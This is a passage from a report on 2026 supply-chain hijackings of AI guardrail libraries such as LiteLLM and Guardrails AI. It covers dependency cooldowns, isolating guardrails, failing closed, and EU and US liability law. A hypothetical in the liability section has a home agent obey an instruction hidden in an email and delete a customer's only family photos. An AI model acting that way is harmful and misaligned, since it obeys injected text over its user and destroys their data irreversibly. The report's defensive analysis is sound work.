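The share of installs that fetched the malicious version may have been lower in October. The cloud security company Wiz put downloads of that version at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). At March's rate, LiteLLM would have had about 177,000 installs during the 104 minutes the malicious version was on PyPI, so the share would be roughly 28%. But LiteLLM's normal traffic may have changed in seven months, and Wiz may count downloads differently from PyPI.

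### Waiting three days

Developers who do want new versions can set a waiting period, so that the installer takes the newest release that has reached a set age. The programmer William Woodruff made the best-known case for this in November 2025. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he called waiting periods "empirically effective" and, for most people, free.

Installers have adopted cooldowns quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists support in all three major Python installers (pip, uv and Poetry) and in five JavaScript ones. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* partly justifies this default with a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*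 gives twelve hours as the bare minimum and a week as the usual advice.

| Waiting period | Who uses or suggests it | Comparison with known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | The code editor VS Code, for automatic updates of extensions | Longer than LiteLLM's October exposure on PyPI, shorter than its March exposure |
| 12 hours | Datadog, as a minimum | Longer than two npm attacks that lasted about three to five hours |
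| 3 days | Dependabot by default, PyPI as an example | Longer than every 2026 hijacking described above whose exposure is known |
| 7 days | The usual advice | Longer than eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined |
| 21 days | Snyk, for automatic upgrades | Shorter than the 34 days of the xz backdoor and the eleven weeks of event-stream |

Among the 2026 hijackings, telnyx had the longest known exposure, at 3 hours and 42 minutes. It isn't public when PyPI quarantined Guardrails AI, but researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours. A three-day wait therefore leaves a wide margin for this kind of attack.

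A waiting period doesn't cover every installation. One set in pip or uv applies only to Python packages, so it would not have protected a server that fetched LiteLLM's "latest" Docker image in October. One set in Dependabot doesn't stop a developer from installing a ten-minute-old release by hand, so PyPI recommends setting a waiting period for the whole machine. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?*, an account of introducing waiting periods, also advises teams to require a minimum version of uv, because releases before 0.9.17 don't support a relative period such as "7 days".

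### What waiting costs

A waiting period delays security fixes as well as malware. This delay is riskier than it used to be, because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix. LiteLLM now assumes that "attack traffic, that previously followed advisories, now follows releases". If that is right, a team that waits three days to install a security fix is exposed during that time to anyone who has studied the fix.

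Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, try to avoid this by skipping the waiting period for security updates, but they normally need a published advisory to identify one. In one case this year, LiteLLM released a fix for a serious flaw in how its gateway checks keys and published the advisory later. Until then, an update tool would have treated the fix as an ordinary release and held it back. Owners could prevent this delay by publishing the advisory with the fix, as LiteLLM plans to do for the most severe flaws once its private registry is running.

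How much the delay matters depends on who can reach the software. An attacker needs a connection to LiteLLM's gateway to exploit a flaw in how it checks keys, so a company that runs the gateway on an internal network can more safely delay an update than one whose gateway is open to the internet. A hijacked package can do harm without any connection from outside, because the victim installs it. For a guardrail library inside a private network, waiting three days probably prevents more harm than it causes, as long as somebody watches for urgent advisories and can override the setting.

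Some critics doubt the value of waiting before installing new package releases. The pseudonymous blogger insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, accepted only one argument for waiting periods, that they are easy to set up. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that "time is a pretty weak proxy" for trust, because some malicious packages look normal until they find the right target. Sonatype sells other ways of screening packages, but the xz and event-stream attacks support its point, since both went undetected for a long time.

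Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the malware first. If everyone waited three days and nobody checked the new version, everyone would install the malware on the fourth day. In the March attack on LiteLLM, according to Snyk, a developer named McMahon found the malware because his computer ran out of memory shortly after he installed the package. The attackers had made a mistake that caused their program to start itself repeatedly. The security company Trend Micro wrote "We got lucky" in *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. If McMahon had been waiting three days, he wouldn't have installed the package and found the malware when he did.

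Supporters can reply that scanners and researchers examine new releases immediately, even if ordinary users wait. They did so with Guardrails AI in May and LiteLLM in October. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared about two hours after the upload. Companies like Socket sell early detection, so they have a reason to keep looking even if all their customers wait. The reply is convincing for popular packages, but a small dependency with a few hundred downloads a week may attract no such attention, in which case waiting only delays the installation.

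Datadog also expects that, as waiting periods become more common, patient attackers may delay activating their malware until the period is over. Scanners that read code can catch malware before it runs, but they are less likely to catch malware that is carefully disguised.

### The LiteLLM limit in Guardrails AI

A library's maintainers sometimes decide which versions of a dependency its users can install. In May 2026, Guardrails AI accepted LiteLLM versions from 1.37.14 up to, but not including, 1.82.6. That limit excluded both malicious versions from March, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, but also 1.83.0, the clean version that followed the attack, and every later fix.

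On 19 May, elfrost scanned the library and found seven known advisories against the LiteLLM versions it allowed. PyPI had long since removed the malicious versions, so the limit was no longer needed to protect users from them, and it kept users from installing available fixes.

LiteLLM has described four of the seven flaws, and all four were in its proxy server, the gateway that other programs connect to. An attacker needed a valid key to exploit two of them. A third let people bypass the login, but only on gateways using a login method that is off by default. The fourth was the flaw in checking keys, which LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.7. A shop that used Guardrails AI inside its own program and never started the proxy was probably in little danger from these four.

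Users who ran the gateway in the same Python environment as Guardrails AI couldn't upgrade LiteLLM without exceeding Guardrails AI's version limit, because an environment normally holds only one version of each package. They could have moved the gateway to a separate environment with its own version of LiteLLM, but they first had to know that the limit existed.

The reason for the limit is unknown. elfrost suggested that a newer LiteLLM might be incompatible, or that nobody had revisited the setting. The limit could also have been a response to the hijacking, since Snyk dates Guardrails AI 0.9.3 to 24 March, the day of the attack. If so, it made sense only until the clean version appeared a week later. elfrost reported the problem publicly on the day of the scan, and Guardrails AI has since released versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. It isn't clear whether either raised the limit, so developers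 should check which LiteLLM versions the current release accepts and run a dependency scanner on the installed packages.

A pin in the shop's own lock file carries the same risk. It needs a date on which somebody will look at it again.

### Keeping keys away from the checker

Precautions against bad versions will sometimes fail, and the harm then depends on what the malicious code can read. A guardrail needs the text it checks and the rules it applies. If a validator consults a second language model, it also needs a key for that model. The guardrail doesn't need the shop's payment key, its customer database or the token its developers use to publish software.

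Running the guardrail as a second program on the same server may not isolate it from the agent. According to Martin, Microsoft found that the October malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. A container or a separate machine is safer, because it has its own files and settings. Guardrails AI already recommends Docker for its server mode in production, though it gives speed and scale as the reasons.

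The shop should also restrict the container's outgoing connections to the few addresses it needs. In October the malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's name, according to Cornelißen. Somebody reading the logs could easily have mistaken this for normal traffic, but a list of permitted addresses would have blocked it. On cloud servers the malware also requested the credentials that the provider issues to the server, so the guardrail's server should have as few permissions as possible.

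A gateway is harder to contain because it needs keys to work. The October malware took the keys for AI models from the gateway's database. Users can at least run their guardrails in a separate container from the gateway and restrict who can add guardrails. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* describes a flaw in LiteLLM's custom guardrail feature, fixed in version 1.82.0, that let an attacker run code in the gateway's container and read its secrets. Gateways were especially exposed if they had no master key, the main administrator password, which was free to set.

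Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly and work only for the program that requested them. Okta sells a service that does this, but the October attack supports the advice. Martin reported that about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Tokens that lasted an hour would mostly have expired by then. They wouldn't have helped on a machine where the malware was still running, since it could steal the next token too.

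### Planning for a check that fails

For a refund agent, the guardrail should fail closed, so that no money moves while the check is down. The shop could still let the agent answer questions about opening hours and send refund requests to staff. Developers should check this setting after each upgrade, because owners may present failing open as a convenience. For example, LiteLLM advertised an option in *v1.83.3-stable* that lets guardrail failures "degrade gracefully instead of blocking the request".

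Failing closed doesn't help when a check runs but examines the wrong thing. LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* fixed a bug that made text guardrails on one of the gateway's interfaces scan an empty message. The guardrails would have found nothing wrong and let the requests through. As a simple precaution, users can send a fake card number through the agent every hour and raise an alarm if the guardrails don't catch it. This would have revealed the empty scans, even if an attacker rather than a bug had caused them.

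A second guardrail reduces reliance on the first, but it matters where the second one runs. LiteLLM has let developers chain guardrails since *v1.81.12*, but a gateway bug that passes along an empty message would leave every text check in the chain with nothing to inspect. Each extra library also adds dependencies that an attacker could hijack. The shop would do better with a different kind of check in a different place, such as a rule in its payment system that refuses any automatic refund above £100. That rule would hold even if the model, the gateway and the guardrail library all failed.

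A shop should also be able to replace its guardrail at short notice. During PyPI's quarantine of Guardrails AI in May, the company advised users to get a clean version from GitHub. A team that had saved a tested container image could have restarted its servers without downloading anything. A saved copy is less useful if the owner abandons the library. In that case, the shop needs an alternative it has already tested on its own messages, and code that calls the guardrail from one place so that it can switch without rewriting the agent.

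### What a small firm can manage

Two developers could do much of this in a few days. A lock file with checksums takes one command, and a waiting period takes a line or two of configuration. Moving the guardrail into its own container and capping refunds in the payment system take more work, but both are well within the ability of people who can build an agent. Dependabot applies a waiting period to its routine updates by default, which may help more of the firms that use it than advice would.

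Users couldn't review the code of dozens of dependencies, or of each new release. Okta advises companies to fetch packages through one central point that scans them first, and to consider building them from source. A bank can employ people to run such a system, but a small firm would have to buy it as a service and trust another supplier.

Responding to an attack may be the hardest part. After the October hijacking, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the bad version to change every password and access key that the computer could reach. A small firm may not have a list of those keys, and the attacker was testing stolen keys that same day. If the guardrail can't reach most of a firm's keys, the firm has far fewer to change.

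Even larger customers can be slow to act on a direct warning. On 6 October, before the hijacking, LiteLLM finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only users with an enterprise licence, and it tried to notify all of them privately. The company struggled to reach every affected customer and get the fix installed, and it kept the flaw secret a week longer than intended. These customers had a contract and a named supplier, while a firm that uses the free library would have to notice the advisory on its own.

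## Who is liable when a guardrail library fails?

A contract can settle who pays for a failure and who must repair it. Most firms that use a free guardrail library have no agreement with its author beyond an open source licence, which rules out compensation. Their customers haven't agreed to that licence. A harmed customer may be able to claim from the library's author, or only from the company that sold the finished product, depending on the country, the kind of harm and whether the author makes money from the library.

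### What "as is" excludes

NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI use the Apache 2.0 licence, and LLM Guard uses the MIT licence. Under both licences, the author gives no warranty that the library works or suits any particular purpose. Both also exclude the author's liability for damage, whether the claim is for breach of contract or negligence. If an online shop's guardrail lets an agent issue a false refund of £900, the shop has little chance of recovering the money from the library's author.

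The Apache licence disclaims liability except where the law doesn't allow it, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of such exceptions. A maintainer who planted a backdoor, as Jia Tan did in xz, could not rely on the disclaimer. The MIT licence has no such wording, but courts in many countries would probably reach the same result, because they don't let a standard clause exclude liability for deliberate harm.

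Under either licence, a vendor can sell a warranty that the original author refuses to give. The Apache licence expressly allows anyone who passes the software on to charge for a warranty or accept liability, as long as they do so only on their own behalf.

The disclaimers also don't directly stop the shop's customers from suing the author, because the customers never accepted the licence. They would still need a legal basis for the claim, and a volunteer who gave code away to strangers may have owed those customers no legal duty.

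### The lawsuits against Mercor

In the United States, people who had worked for Mercor sued after LiteLLM was hijacked in March 2026. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train AI models. On 31 March it confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including recorded interviews, passports and source code, according to compliancehub.wiki.

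The first suits followed a day later. They are class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. compliancehub.wiki counted five by 7 April, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* later reported at least seven. The table lists the five suits with known case names.

| Suit | Filed in 2026 | Federal court | Defendants | Main complaint |
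|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deboni | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Mercor was negligent with contractors' data |
| Gill | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Mercor lacked basic security, such as encryption |
| Esson | 1 April | Northern California | Mercor | Mercor failed to protect tax forms it had collected over a year |
| White and Beltran | Amended 5 April | Northern Texas | Mercor, LiteLLM's maker, Delve, unnamed AI companies | Weak security, false certificates and misuse of contractors' data |
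| Ananthula | 21 April | Northern California | Mercor and others | Negligence and breaches of privacy and consumer law |

The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, breach of privacy, breach of implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. An implied contract is an unwritten promise, such as one to protect the passports and tax forms that a company asks for. The unjust enrichment claim is that Mercor profited unfairly at the contractors' expense. The Ananthula suit also relies on a federal law about background checks and credit reports, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page from Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the suit.

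Most of these claims concern Mercor's own precautions. Lisa Gill alleges that Mercor did not require a second login step, encrypt sensitive data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. If a court agrees, Gill could win without proving that LiteLLM's maker did anything wrong. A company that builds on a free library may therefore be liable for how much a hijacked version could access.

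The Texas suit by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran also names BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, and Delve, the firm behind LiteLLM's disputed security certificates. The plaintiffs say that Mercor and others relied on the certificates, and that LiteLLM tacitly admitted they were inadequate when it left Delve after the attack. US federal courts generally don't accept a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, so the second argument may fail.

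The claim against BerriAI has other weak points. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and the contractors probably never saw LiteLLM's certificates. The contractors would have to show that BerriAI owed a duty to people whose data another company held, and that BerriAI's carelessness led to the theft. BerriAI could blame the compromised scanner, but a court might well consider BerriAI careless for letting the scanner read the publishing token.

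Even a successful class action may pay each person very little. compliancehub.wiki cites a Cornerstone Research survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021, in which people typically received $1 to $5 each. At that rate, the more than 40,000 people in Gill's proposed class would receive roughly $40,000 to $200,000 in total, before legal costs. The stolen passports and interviews could justify much more, and people with documented losses usually receive larger sums.

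A search in December 2026 found no report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal in any of the suits. In April, compliancehub.wiki predicted that the Californian cases would merge and that the Texas case might move to another court. Its account may not be fully reliable, because it dates the hijacking three days later than PyPI does. All the suits are about stolen data, so courts could decide them without considering who is liable when a guardrail wrongly lets an agent act.

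### Security duties in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of the responsibility for a product's security on its manufacturer, meaning whoever markets it under their own name. The act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A company that sells an agent as an app would have to comply. A shop that only offers a chat agent on its website probably wouldn't, because the act mostly excludes websites and cloud services that aren't part of a product it covers.

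Manufacturers must take care that third-party components don't weaken their product, even if those components are free and their authors have no duties under the act. The suggested checks include reviewing a component's security update history, searching public databases for known flaws and running extra tests. How much checking a component needs depends on the risk. A manufacturer who reviewed LLM Guard's update history would have seen the long gaps between releases. Searching the databases would have helped less with the installer flaw in Guardrails AI, because their entries conflicted on whether a fix existed.

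A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must also deal with flaws in the whole product, including components, for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. If a library's owner archives it in the second year, the manufacturer has to repair, replace or remove the library. The manufacturer must also keep a software bill of materials, which need only include direct dependencies.

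People who develop free software without trying to make money from it have none of these duties. A free component counts as commercial only if its original maker monetises it. Neither regular releases nor financial support from companies makes a project commercial. But it might count as commercial if the maker charges more for technical support than it costs, uses the software to sell other services, or seeks a profit from donations. Registries such as PyPI don't become distributors just by hosting packages.

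The act creates a separate role for open-source stewards. A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Some foundations will qualify and some companies may, but a volunteer acting alone can't, because a steward must be a legal entity.

| Role | Example | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A company that sells an agent | Secure design, checks on components, security fixes, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
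| Open-source steward | A foundation that supports a guardrail library | A written security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
| Non-commercial developer | A volunteer who maintains a small package | None | None |

A startup such as Guardrails AI or BerriAI is harder to classify. BerriAI sells an enterprise version of LiteLLM, and a court or regulator could treat the free version either as part of the same business or as a separate component that earns nothing. The first reading seems more likely where the free library exists mainly to attract customers, but the outcome will depend on how authorities apply the act.

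The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must now warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or of a severe security incident. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell affected users. These rules apply to products already on sale.

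LiteLLM was hijacked in October, six weeks after this start date. The act's definition of a severe incident includes one that puts malicious code into a product, so BerriAI probably had to report the hijacking if LiteLLM counts as a commercial product. Its public posts to users would not have replaced a report to the authorities. A company that had shipped the compromised version inside its own agent would also have had to report that. Authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can fine them for missing the later ones.

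The rest of the manufacturers' duties start on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet them only if someone substantially modifies them later. Fines under the act go to the authorities, so customers need another law to recover their losses.

### Compensation for defective software

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a customer can claim compensation by showing that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, without having to show that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than its original wording, which the EU corrected in May (Council of the EU, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

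The new directive treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so it covers a hosted agent that the Cyber Resilience Act might leave out. Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But if a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer for a defect in the free part. According to the recitals, the introductory notes on the law's aims, the free software's developer would not be liable.

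The maker of a paid component can be liable alongside the product's manufacturer. If both are liable, the injured person may claim the full amount from either. An "as is" clause doesn't affect that person's rights, because companies can't use a contract to limit their liability to someone their product has injured. If the component maker is outside the EU, as most guardrail companies are, the importer or the maker's official representative in the EU can also be liable.

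The directive's limits on the damage it covers matter more for guardrails. It covers only private individuals and only some of what can go wrong with an agent.

| What happens to the customer | Covered by the directive? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives dangerous repair advice and the customer gets an electric shock | Yes | National law on negligence |
| The agent deletes the customer's family photos | Yes, unless the customer can restore them for free | Contract |
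| The agent deletes files the customer also uses for work | No | Contract |
| The agent leaks the customer's passport | Not for the leak alone | Data protection law |
| The agent sends the customer's money to a fraudster | No, if the only loss is money | Contract or payment law |

Companies buy guardrails largely to stop leaks and wrong payments, but the directive doesn't cover losses from either. A customer whose data leaks could seek compensation under the EU's data protection rules, normally from the company that decided how to use the data. A shop that loses money to false refunds can't claim under the directive because it isn't a private individual. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, if it has one.

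### The AI Act's exception for free components

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement sets out the information and help the company needs to comply with the act. Suppliers that publish their tools or components under a free and open source licence don't have to sign one.

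A recruitment company could therefore use a free guardrail library without any agreement from its maintainer, but would still have to make the whole system comply. The exception doesn't apply to general-purpose AI models, so it might not cover a guardrail that comes with a large language model. The rule concerns cooperation between companies and gives a harmed job applicant no right to compensation.

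The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, so a company needs to check which date now applies to its system. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will generally satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too.

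### One harmed customer, nine cases

Suppose a company sells an agent in the EU in 2028. The agent runs on customers' home computers, where it sorts files, answers email and pays bills. A free guardrail library is meant to block mass deletions. One day the library fails, and the agent follows an instruction hidden in an email and deletes the only copy of a customer's family photos.

The customer's best claim is against the seller, regardless of who wrote the library. The table shows who might have to pay under the Product Liability Directive.

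| Failure | A volunteer wrote the library | A startup with a paid version wrote it | A non-profit foundation supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | The seller | The seller, perhaps also the startup | The seller |
| Abandonment | The seller | The seller, perhaps also the startup | The seller |
| Missed attack | The seller, if the agent counts as defective | The seller, perhaps also the startup, if their products count as defective | The seller, if the agent counts as defective |

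The foundation's column assumes that it doesn't sell the software or related services. If it did, its position would be closer to the startup's.

In the hijacking, an attacker publishes a version of the library that allows every action, and the seller's update system installs it. The seller can't reduce its liability to the customer by blaming a third party such as the attacker. It also can't easily argue that the agent was safe when the customer bought it, because the seller controlled the update that made it unsafe. The startup has a better defence, because it could argue that the attacker, not the startup, put the malicious version on the market. That argument looks stronger if the attacker uploaded the version with a stolen token than if the startup's own pipeline built and signed it.

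If the owner had abandoned the library, the seller would remain responsible for safety updates as long as it could still send updates to the agent. It could hardly claim it had no warning after the library's repository had been read-only for two years. The startup's position is less clear. A company that archives a project can usually still publish new versions, so a customer might argue that the startup still controlled the library. The startup would reply that it had stopped supplying the library and that the seller chose to keep using it.

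A missed attack is the hardest case for the customer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and no detector catches every attack. But a court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, has failed to do so. A guardrail is similar, so a customer could use its failure as evidence of a defect. A warning that the library may miss some attacks would not by itself make an unsafe agent safe.

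The seller could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might work for a new kind of attack. It would probably fail for an instruction hidden in an email, since developers have known about prompt injection for years. Some EU countries may not allow it.

The customer would have trouble proving what happened inside the agent, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results. If the seller refuses, the court will presume that the agent was defective unless the seller proves otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption if a defect seems likely but the technology is too complex for the customer to prove it.

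The Cyber Resilience Act would also apply, because the agent went on sale after December 2027. An authority could fine the seller for never checking the library or for ignoring known flaws. The customer could cite that violation in the compensation claim, since a court presumes a product is defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A volunteer would have no duties under the act. A startup could count as a manufacturer, and a foundation might have to report the hijacking if it affected the systems the foundation provides for developing the library. The AI Act's rule on suppliers would probably not apply, because an agent that sorts photos and pays bills is unlikely to count as high-risk.

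After paying, the seller might try to recover the money from the library's author. It would get nothing from the volunteer, whose licence excludes such claims. It could pursue the startup if that company was also liable, but the directive lets small software makers and their business customers agree that the customer won't seek repayment. Courts will have to decide whether an ordinary "as is" clause counts as such an agreement.

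In the United States, the same customer would probably sue the seller for breach of contract or negligence, but the seller's terms might cap the damages or require private arbitration. A claim against the library's author would face the problems that White and Beltran face in Texas. Those problems would be greater if the author were a volunteer, who has no certificates to advertise and probably little money. The customer could point to weak account security if someone hijacked the library. If the author abandoned the library or it missed an attack, the customer would find it harder to explain why the author owed a stranger any further work.

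If the customer is a business, the European directive provides no compensation, and the business depends on its contract with the seller. Before buying, the business should settle what the seller will pay for, up to what limit, and whether that includes failures in free components.

### Will liability drive volunteers away?

After the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, free software organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to the encyclopaedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. A volunteer who earns nothing from a library would be foolish to risk a €15 million fine by maintaining it. Even a small risk of a lawsuit could persuade someone like Dominic Tarr to delete a package or hand it to the first person who asks.

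The final laws largely meet this objection by exempting volunteers. Someone who writes a library as a hobby has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and no liability under the Product Liability Directive, even if thousands of companies build it into their products. Thomas Depierre and the Pelican Crossing blog argued for a similar division of responsibility.

The exemptions don't fully protect maintainers, because both depend on where commercial activity begins. Companies can give a project money without making it commercial, but a maintainer who sells support for a profit may count as a manufacturer. That maintainer would need legal advice, which a part-time income may not cover. Grants and salaries from a foundation carry less risk, which is another reason to prefer them for small packages.

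The Product Liability Directive also leaves other national laws in place, so a volunteer who caused harm through serious carelessness could in theory face an ordinary negligence claim. Few customers would bring one, since the seller has more money and is easier to sue.

Extra work may deter volunteers more than lawsuits do. Manufacturers have to check their components and report any flaws they find to the maintainers, who can't safely ignore these reports. Some manufacturers will also send questionnaires, which maintainers can ignore if they have little time to answer. Manufacturers also have to share their fixes, which should help if the fixes need little correction. The Commission can also set up voluntary security assessments for free software, and manufacturers and public bodies could pay for these instead of the maintainer.

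It is too early to know whether volunteers will leave. The reporting duties have applied for less than three months, the Product Liability Directive starts on 9 December, and manufacturers have another year before they must show that they checked their components.
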